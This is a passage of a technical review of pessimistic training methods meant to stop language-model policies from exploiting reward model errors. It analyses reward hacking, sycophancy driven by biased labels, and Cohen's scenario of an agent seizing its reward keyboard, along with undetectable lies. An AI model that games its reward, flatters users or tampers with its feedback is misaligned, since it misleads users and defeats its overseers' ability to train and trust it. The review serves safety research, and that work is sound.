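Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a gold reward model. Under ordinary PPO the predicted reward kept rising after the gold reward had begun to fall. Under AdvPO the gold reward stayed high and the policy stayed near its starting point. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences. GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on which response came first, so they combined them with human judgments. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties:

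| Opponent | Summaries | Assistant dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 75 – 18 | 31 – 20 |
| PPO with baseline responses | 55 – 39 | 35.5 – 25 |
| AdvPO without baseline responses | 74 – 17 | 36.5 – 30.5 |
| PPO with a separate penalty for each response | 67 – 30 | 36 – 24.5 |

Much of AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries seems to come from the baseline responses, because the lead is far smaller when PPO has them too. Removing them from AdvPO turns relative pessimism into absolute pessimism, and its summaries became much worse. ATAC's hopping results on mixed data also became much worse with absolute pessimism. The comparison with separate penalties is less informative, because the method that used them apparently had no baseline responses either.

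Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for a separate adversary for each response. Their method, SignCert-PO, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. For each response, SignCert-PO calculates how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to put the response's reward on the other side of the average. If a response scores 0.5 above the average and its embedding is a distance of 2 from the group's mean, the weights would have to move by $0.5/2 = 0.25$. If the adversary may move them by 0.1, the response's influence on training falls by 40%.

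In tests with a gold reward model, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings among the methods compared, which included AdvPO. SignCert-PO needs only the reward model and the sampled responses. AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to build $\Sigma$, and developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have it.

### A worst-case preference model

A reward function ranks responses in a single order, but people's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A preference model can represent circular preferences because it predicts the probability $p(y,y')$ that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) look for a policy with a high worst-case probability of beating an opponent.

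If the adversary may choose any opponent as well as any preference model that fits the data, the most pessimistic policy can be absurd. Suppose A always beats B, and nobody has compared C with either. A policy that always gives A has a worst-case win rate of 0%, because the opponent might always give C and C might always beat A. A policy that gives A and C half the time each has a worst-case win rate of 25%, the highest possible, so a pessimistic method would choose it even though C is untested.

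Gupta and colleagues fix this in theory by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover. Always giving A then wins at least half the time. More generally, their policy beats any covered policy with probability at least $\tfrac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $C$ measures coverage and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average disagreement on the data between preference models that still fit the data. The data must determine preferences quite precisely for this guarantee to be strong. With $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, the guaranteed win rate is 30%.

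The practical algorithm, P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimization), solves

$$\max_\pi\min_p\;p(\pi,\bar\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The opponent $\bar\pi$ is a moving average of the policy's past versions, and the $\lambda$ term keeps $p$ close to the fitted preference model $\hat p$ on the data. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward the adversary for moving away from $\hat p$.) Training alternates between gradient steps on the policy and on the preference model. A mixing parameter can pull the opponent towards the data, but the experiments set it to zero because the reference policy was already similar to the policy that produced the data.

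A companion method, PRPO (pessimistic reward-based policy optimization), uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate $p$ from a reward function. This limits what the policy can gain from an extreme reward. A lead of 5 in reward gives a 99.3% chance of winning, so raising the lead to 10 adds less than one percentage point. Both methods keep a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.00001.

Gupta and colleagues tested the methods on summaries with a 770-million-parameter policy and on assistant dialogues with an 8-billion-parameter policy, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. On summaries, P3O's best version won 65% of comparisons against DPO's best, 63% against REINFORCE (a simple policy gradient method), and 53% against PRPO. By the end of training, P3O's win rate against DPO had risen to 72% because DPO had got worse, and its win rate against Pessimistic DPO was 67%.

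With a weak KL penalty, REINFORCE exploited the fitted reward model. The model kept predicting that REINFORCE's summaries would beat the reference policy's nearly every time, while Gemini preferred them less and less. P3O and PRPO showed no such decline in 20,000 training steps.

### What a judge's win rate can show

A win rate from a separate judge can reveal severe exploitation, as it did for PPO without a penalty (7.2%), but not errors that the judge and the reward model share. In Gupta and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the strongest method was Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. Gemini preferred Nash-EMA's responses to P3O's 67% of the time, but they were also 40–50% longer, and over half of them were lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked Gemini to prefer helpful responses that were "not overly verbose", Nash-EMA's win rate against P3O fell to 41%, which reversed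 the ranking.

The judge's instructions may also have affected the results on summaries. The prompt for that task described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", and P3O and PRPO produced shorter summaries than the other methods. Their lead could come from exploiting the reward's bias towards length less, from the judge's instruction to prefer short summaries, or from both.

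Showing exploitation also requires measuring both predicted and true reward throughout training, and a final win rate leaves out predicted reward. Zhang and colleagues report both, using a gold reward model as the measure of true reward, and Gupta and colleagues do the same using Gemini's preferences. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the collapse without a penalty is hard to explain except by exploitation, but a gap of one or two points between methods could have many causes.

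### Lowering each response's reward separately

PET, AdvPO and P3O choose one worst case for the whole policy. It is simpler to lower each response's reward according to how uncertain it is, as the cautious ensemble rules do. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive those rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution $p$, for example the spread of an ensemble's scores. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$, at a cost:

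$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The policy then trains on the effective reward $\tilde r$ in place of the ordinary one. Suppose a response's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With $\beta = 1$, the effective reward is

$$-\log\frac{1+e^{-1}}{2}\approx 0.38.$$

The adversary raises the probability of a zero reward from 50% to 73%. This lowers the expected reward to 0.27, and the KL penalty adds 0.11. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing $p$ much, so the effective reward is close to the average, 0.5. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest possible reward.

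If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the formula becomes $m - s^2/(2\beta)$, which is the ensemble rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version for small ensembles, but warn that it can be too pessimistic at small $\beta$. For the reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two versions give:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
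|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | −0.750 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation is far below the lowest reward the response could have. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the KL penalty's weight as $\beta$, and that weight is often 0.1 or less. They note that the two weights could differ. With five reward models, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%. The paper contains no experiments.

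Like other separate penalties, the formula can also combine worst cases that can't all be true at once.

### Choosing among sampled responses

Best-of-$N$ selection uses a reward model without training a policy on it, so a developer can add pessimism when choosing the response. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from each candidate's reward:

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

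$T$ is a layer of internal features in the reward model, and $P$ is a small network trained to predict those features on typical responses. A large prediction error indicates an unusual response, for which the reward may be unreliable. Yu and colleagues call the penalty caution because exploration methods in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty. Training $P$ needs prompts and sampled responses but no labels.

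They tested it on problems with known answers, so they could measure exploitation without a judge. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced up to 512 responses to each problem, and $P$ trained only on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and then at $N = 512$:

| Problems | Reward alone | Reward with caution | Caution alone |
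|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

When responses were chosen by the reward alone, sampling more of them eventually made the answers worse on all three sets. Caution greatly reduced this decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard and slightly reduced it on MATH-500. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best, so using the reward model made the answers worse there.

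Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 responses, although the solution lacked the required answer format. With caution applied, it fell to 996th, and a correct solution in the required format rose from 976th to first. A penalty on unusual responses favours the expected format whether or not the reasoning is right, and it would also lower the score of an excellent but unusual solution.

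Larger versions of $P$ predicted the reward model's features with about half the error of the small ones but gave slightly worse selections, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network removed most of the benefit.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies pessimism to the distribution of selected responses rather than to their individual rewards. Its method uses a form of the χ² penalty from χPO and accepts each sampled response with a probability that depends on its reward. For rewards up to $R_{\max}$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the method can make a response at most about $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 10 times, whereas ordinary best-of-512 selection can make a response up to 512 times as likely.

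Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative, because it holds back all unusual responses, including good ones whose rewards are accurate. Xu and colleagues tried the method as a baseline for PET but left it out of their results after it got a low win rate. They acknowledge that their test probably underestimated the method, because they used 64 samples per prompt and the original work used 8,192.

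## Whether pessimism stops the policy from exploiting errors

Pessimistic rewards and penalties on unusual responses reduced exploitation in several tests. To rely on them, a developer also needs a reason to expect that they will protect against errors nobody has found yet. The usual argument for this depends on premises that hold only in some settings.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose a policy begins to gain predicted reward through an error. The adversary, which in MAHALO consists of the reward model and the critic, can switch to another hypothesis that fits the data just as well and gives the behaviour a low reward. The behaviour then stops paying, and the policy gives it up. For this to work, four things have to be true:

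1. The harmful errors are overestimates of behaviour that the data barely cover.
2. The true reward is among the hypotheses that the adversary may choose.
3. The adversary finds a low enough hypothesis as fast as the policy moves.
4. The adversary keeps adapting for as long as the policy keeps learning.

MAHALO's performance guarantee assumes realizability and an exact solution of the game, which rule out the middle two cases. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that keeps training after the adversary has stopped.

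### A world-model as the adversary

Michael Cohen has made the strongest case for pessimism as a safety method, including for systems that tamper with their own feedback. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they account for more than a set share $q$ of its belief, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return under those models. It can also let a mentor, for example a person, choose the next action, and tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than the agent's own worst case.

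Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Take the true world-model and change it so that all rewards are zero once some event $E$ occurs. Until then, the changed model makes exactly the same predictions as the true one, so no observation can count against it. If the changed model is among those the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks an action with a better worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

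$$1 - \frac{1-q}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent gave the changed model at the outset. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% assurance requires $q = 99.999999\%$.

The designers need a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event, but they don't have to describe the event in advance. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the agent learns to favour the action with the higher reward. However, nobody could run such an agent except with very simple sets of models.

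Cohen's forum post of the same name, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), applies the idea to tampering. An advanced agent might explain its rewards as reflecting either how satisfied its operators are or which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Both explanations fit the past equally well, because satisfied operators press the right keys. An agent that gives enough weight to the keyboard explanation has a reason to seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also considers the satisfaction explanation expects a takeover to leave the operators dissatisfied, which limits the takeover's worst-case value.

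The post also sketches a more practical version, in which an adversary looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad, and the agent would then train inside that model. Suppose the training data contain many lies, all of which received the lowest reward. The data then fit both a model in which every lie is punished and one in which only detected lies are. The adversary can choose the first, where even a lie too subtle for any human to detect earns the lowest reward. The policy can try such lies there and learn to avoid them. Similarly, if the data contain only failed attempts at tampering, the adversary can assume that successful attempts would be punished too.

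This argument depends on accurate labels. If the judges missed some lies and rewarded them, "every lie is punished" fits the data worse than "only detected lies are punished", and the adversary may no longer be able to choose it. Developers can write deliberate lies about matters where they know the truth, but this is harder on questions they can't answer.

Too much pessimism also makes an agent useless, because almost any action could end badly under some hypothesis. Cohen acknowledges in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much more capable than its mentor. In a comment on it, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a method that uses no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. An agent might stay more useful if it assumed the worst about only one question, such as whether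 a statement is a lie, and used ordinary estimates for everything else.

MAHALO's adversary is much more limited than a world-model. Its reward model scores a move from one state to the next, so it could distinguish the operators' satisfaction from the keys only if the recorded states included both. Its critic assigns values to actions but doesn't simulate their consequences, so the policy can't try new actions in simulation. RAMBO and ARMOR are closer to having a world-model adversary, because they learn worst-case models of the environment. Cohen and Hutter's agent can consult a mentor and calculates worst cases for as long as it runs. A finished MAHALO policy has no mentor, and the worst-case calculations end with training. Cohen and Hutter's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a reward model and critic.

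### Biased labels

The first two premises fail together when labels are plentiful but wrong. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and a language model can either flatter the user or give a correct answer. The data contain both answers equally often, but the judges overrate flattery. With the weights from the earlier one-step example, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, training leads to these values:

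| | Flattering answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Label | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Policy's probability | 70% | 30% |
| Fitted reward $g$ | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Critic $f$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the one-step formula, the critic gives both answers the same score when the policy flatters 70% of the time, so gradual training stops there. The policy's true reward is then $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.45$, compared with 0.55 for the data. An exact leader would flatter 60% of the time and get a true reward of 0.50.

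Larger weights make the adversary follow the labels more closely, and the result gets worse:

| Weights | Flattering answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = \beta = 0$ (copying the data) | 50% | 0.55 |
| $\alpha = 2,\ \beta = 4$ | 70% | 0.45 |
| $\alpha = 4,\ \beta = 8$ | 90% | 0.35 |
| $\alpha = 20,\ \beta = 40$ | 100% | 0.30 |

A policy that simply maximised the labels would also always flatter, so pessimism helps somewhat when its weight is small. It helps only because it keeps the policy near the data, and plain imitation of the data works better.

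The overestimate is on an answer that makes up half the data, where the adversary is most constrained. The true reward also fits the labels badly, missing them by 0.6 and 0.2, for an average squared error of 0.20. With the combined weight of $4/3$ from the one-step analysis, the policy can do worse than the data by up to $4/3 \times 0.20 \approx 0.27$ under the guarantee. A policy that always flatters would do only 0.25 worse than the data, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy.

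More data from the same judges would make this worse, because the theory recommends raising the weights as the dataset grows. With unbiased labels, higher weights let the policy improve safely on the data, but here they lead to more flattery. Pessimism protects against missing information, whereas the problem here is that many of the labels are wrong. The sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues measured shows that this kind of error is common enough to matter.

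### Good policies from wrong rewards

Robot experiments seem to contradict this. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards, which were zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The policies trained on wrong rewards still did well on many datasets. On some hopping data, ATAC even did better with wrong rewards than with the true ones.

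They attribute this to an incentive they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic learner predicts bad outcomes outside the data, so it favours behaviour that can continue for a long time without leaving the data. Suppose every recorded reward is zero and the learner predicts a reward of −1 for each step outside the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that stays within the data forever has a predicted return of 0. A robot that falls into unrecorded states after 50 steps and stays there has a predicted return of about −61. The learner therefore keeps the robot upright, even though the recorded rewards don't penalize falling.

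For this to lead to good behaviour, the data need what the paper calls a positive bias. This means that any policy that stays within the data for the long term, and earns as much of the wrong reward as it can there, is also nearly optimal under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this property because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Poor data can also have it if the recordings of bad behaviour end early. In most of the hopper and walker datasets, for example, longer recordings have higher returns because an episode ends when the robot falls.

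The effect weakened where this bias was missing, as in halfcheetah, where every recording has the same length. Wrong rewards there usually led at best to policies about as good as the behaviour policy or a copy of it. When the halfcheetah data mixed mediocre and expert runs, performance fell as the rewards became less accurate. On hopper and walker data from many different policies, wrong rewards usually did worse than the true ones. Wider coverage can therefore make a learner more vulnerable to inaccurate rewards, even though it usually helps when rewards are accurate.

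The arm tasks had a different kind of bias. Li, Misra and colleagues marked each success as an end state where the robot could in effect stay forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat behaviour cloning on these tasks, even with wrong rewards.

In the flattery example both answers are in the data, so a policy that always flatters never leaves the data, and a survival instinct gives it no reason to stop flattering. The paper warns that when a dataset is biased against what its user wants, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour. Developers can sometimes create a helpful bias on purpose. The paper tested this on a set of safety tasks by removing every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and then running ATAC and PSPI unchanged. The resulting policies generally had low safety costs, except on tasks that involved moving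 in a circle, and overall they performed comparably to the best specialised method for each task. Doing the same for flattery would mean removing the flattering answers, and anyone who can identify those reliably could also correct their labels.

Given these results, a high benchmark score on hopper data may come from the survival instinct rather than from a good reward model. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend also training every offline method on wrong rewards to show how much of its score depends on the reward. The tests of MAHALO did not include this comparison.

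### Allowing for errors inside the data

An adversarial method can also assume that the labels themselves are unreliable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the developer's imperfect reward, called the proxy, correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. Its method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy with a penalty for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the reference policy.

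*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same assumption to define a game in which an adversary may choose any reward function that has a given correlation $c$ with the proxy on the reference policy's data. The adversary can therefore assign a low reward to common, highly rated behaviour, which MAHALO's adversary can do only by making an error on the labels.

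They rescale the proxy and the possible true rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. With $\tilde R$ for the rescaled proxy, the worst-case return of a policy is

$$c\,\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb E_\pi[\tilde R]^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the average squared coverage ratio under the reference policy, minus 1, so it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Subtracting $\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde R]^2$ removes the part of this shift that the proxy accounts for, leaving the policy's exposure to errors in the proxy.

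Suppose there are four equally common answers, A to D. The proxy gives A and B a reward of 1 and gives C and D −1, and the correlation is 0.71. A policy that always gives A has a proxy reward of 1, but its worst case is −0.29, because A may be overrated. A policy that splits its answers equally between A and B has the same proxy reward, but its worst case is 0.71, because if one is overrated, the other must be underrated. The adversary therefore discourages the policy from concentrating on one highly rated answer when others are rated just as highly.

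The method still requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward. In the flattery example, the labels rank the two answers in the wrong order, so their correlation with the true reward is −1, and no positive $c$ lets the adversary choose the true reward.

The tests used five environments, each with a proxy that left out or distorted something in the true reward. The traffic proxy used speed where the true reward used commuting time, and the pandemic proxy ignored political costs. The others involved blood glucose control, a small grid world with tomatoes to water, and a language model that trained on a small reward model while a much larger one supplied the true reward. Higher numbers are better throughout:

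| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

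The max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five environments, so it avoided reward hacking by the definition above. ORPO failed to beat the reference policy in the pandemic environment, but it earned more true reward than the max-min policy in three environments. The max-min policy's advantage in worst-case reward is less informative, because its training maximised worst-case reward.

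Every worst-case score in the table is also negative. An exact solution would score at least zero, because copying the reference policy scores zero, so training evidently fell well short of solving the game. The theoretical lower bound doesn't guarantee any improvement for these policies, so the evidence that their true reward improved is experimental.

These results also depend heavily on the choice of $c$. Liu, Sun and Zheng report the true reward for nine values of $c$ in each of four environments, and in 23 of these 36 settings the max-min policy earned less than the reference policy. In the traffic environment, only $c = 0.3$ and $c = 0.4$ gave an improvement. The main results used values that performed well, and these were chosen using the worst-case return, which a developer can estimate without the true reward. When some true labels are available, Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating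 $c$ directly from those labels.

A variant limits the adversary's options by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the pandemic environment, it reached a true reward of −9.90, the best of any method. When the adversary could use only the proxy's features, the variant's worst case was a gain of 0.65, and a developer who left out the political feature, as the proxy does, would have seen only this result. When the adversary could also use that feature, the worst case was a loss of 0.17.

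### An adversary that falls behind

Even if some reward function fits the labels and gives the policy a low score, the reward model may not learn it in time. Suppose action A has a labelled reward of 0.5, and action B has no labels and a true reward of 0. The reward model starts by predicting 0.9 for B, and the policy starts by taking each action half the time. In every round, the policy moves 10 percentage points towards the action with the higher predicted reward. If the reward model lowers its prediction for B by 0.4 per round, the two predictions are equal after one round, when the policy takes B 60% of the time. If it lowers the prediction by only 0.1 per round, they take four rounds to become equal. By then the policy takes B 90% of the time, and its true reward has fallen from 0.25 to 0.05. Further training could reverse this, but a developer who stopped there would keep the bad policy.

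The experiments with correlated proxies show a similar problem. Both ORPO and the max-min method rely on a network that estimates how much more often the policy visits a state and action than the reference policy does. In the original version of ORPO, this network received only a few updates per round and underestimated some large departures from the reference policy. Training it more cut the time spent in unfamiliar situations by about half for the traffic policy and by almost 90% for the tomato policy. The true reward rose in the pandemic and glucose environments but fell in the other two, because some of the unfamiliar behaviour had been useful.

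In two environments the network detected no unfamiliar behaviour from any policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that it failed to recognise rare cases. An adversary can't penalise behaviour it fails to detect, however fast it learns. Similarly, the theorem about unprecedented events covers only events that some world-model in the agent's set has enough computation to detect. A large language model trained against a much smaller reward model may learn to give misleading answers that the smaller model can't distinguish from honest ones.

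Some people object that any learned judge just gives the policy another target to exploit, and this is a serious problem if the judge is frozen. The policy can keep searching until it finds an error, and can then keep exploiting it. An adaptive adversary can remove the reward for an error once the policy starts to exploit it. If the policy and the adversary both improve with more computing power, neither will necessarily get ahead of the other.

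The reply works as long as some allowed hypothesis gives the behaviour a low reward. But adapting doesn't add information. In the flattery example, the reward model and critic adapt fully, and the policy still produces more flattery than the data contain. More computing power lets a policy try more kinds of behaviour, but the number of labels grows only if someone collects more. As the policy becomes more capable, more of its behaviour will have a reward that the labels don't determine. The adversary can rate all of that behaviour low, which keeps the policy close to its data, or rely on the reward model's generalisation, which may be wrong.

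### Further training without the adversary

Developers often train a model on fixed data first and then continue online, with a reward model scoring new responses. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious first stage makes the second less safe. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three strengths of the KL penalty (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), then trained each version online to maximise the average score of three small reward models. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems served as the true reward.

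The paper measured the damage by dividing predicted reward and accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the amounts by which reward exceeded accuracy over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the most damage following the most conservative first stage. The paper reports a rank correlation of 1.0 with a significance level below 0.05. But the correlation rests on only three conservatism levels, and three values can occur in six orders, so chance alone would produce this order a sixth of the time.

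The measurements have other problems. The strength of the online KL penalty also depended on the first-stage setting, so the three runs differed in both stages. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning accuracy was ahead of the predicted reward, and it reached about −3 million in the least conservative run. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant and turn an accuracy of 36% into about 3 million.

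Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training makes a model's responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models disagree. Disagreement between the reward models did increase with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09, but entropy, their measure of variety, barely differed among the three models (0.81 to 0.82). They also state that a stronger penalty lowers entropy, while the derivation in their appendix shows that it raises it. They acknowledge that the study needs more settings, models and tasks.

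The experiment is closer to a test of whether earlier caution protects a policy once the training method changes, so even a firmer result would not be direct evidence against pessimistic rewards. The first stage made the policy conservative but fitted the reward models in the ordinary way, and the second stage maximised the average of those models without an adversary. There is little theoretical reason to expect earlier caution to protect the policy. The survival instinct comes from the low values that a pessimistic critic gives to unrecorded behaviour, and those values disappear when a developer replaces the critic. MAHALO's reward also stops being safe to optimise once it is frozen.

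PET is the main exception, since its reward is meant for a policy that trains afterwards. One could test the last premise directly by taking a policy trained with a pessimistic method and continuing its training online, once with the reward frozen and once with the adversary still adapting, and measuring the true reward throughout.
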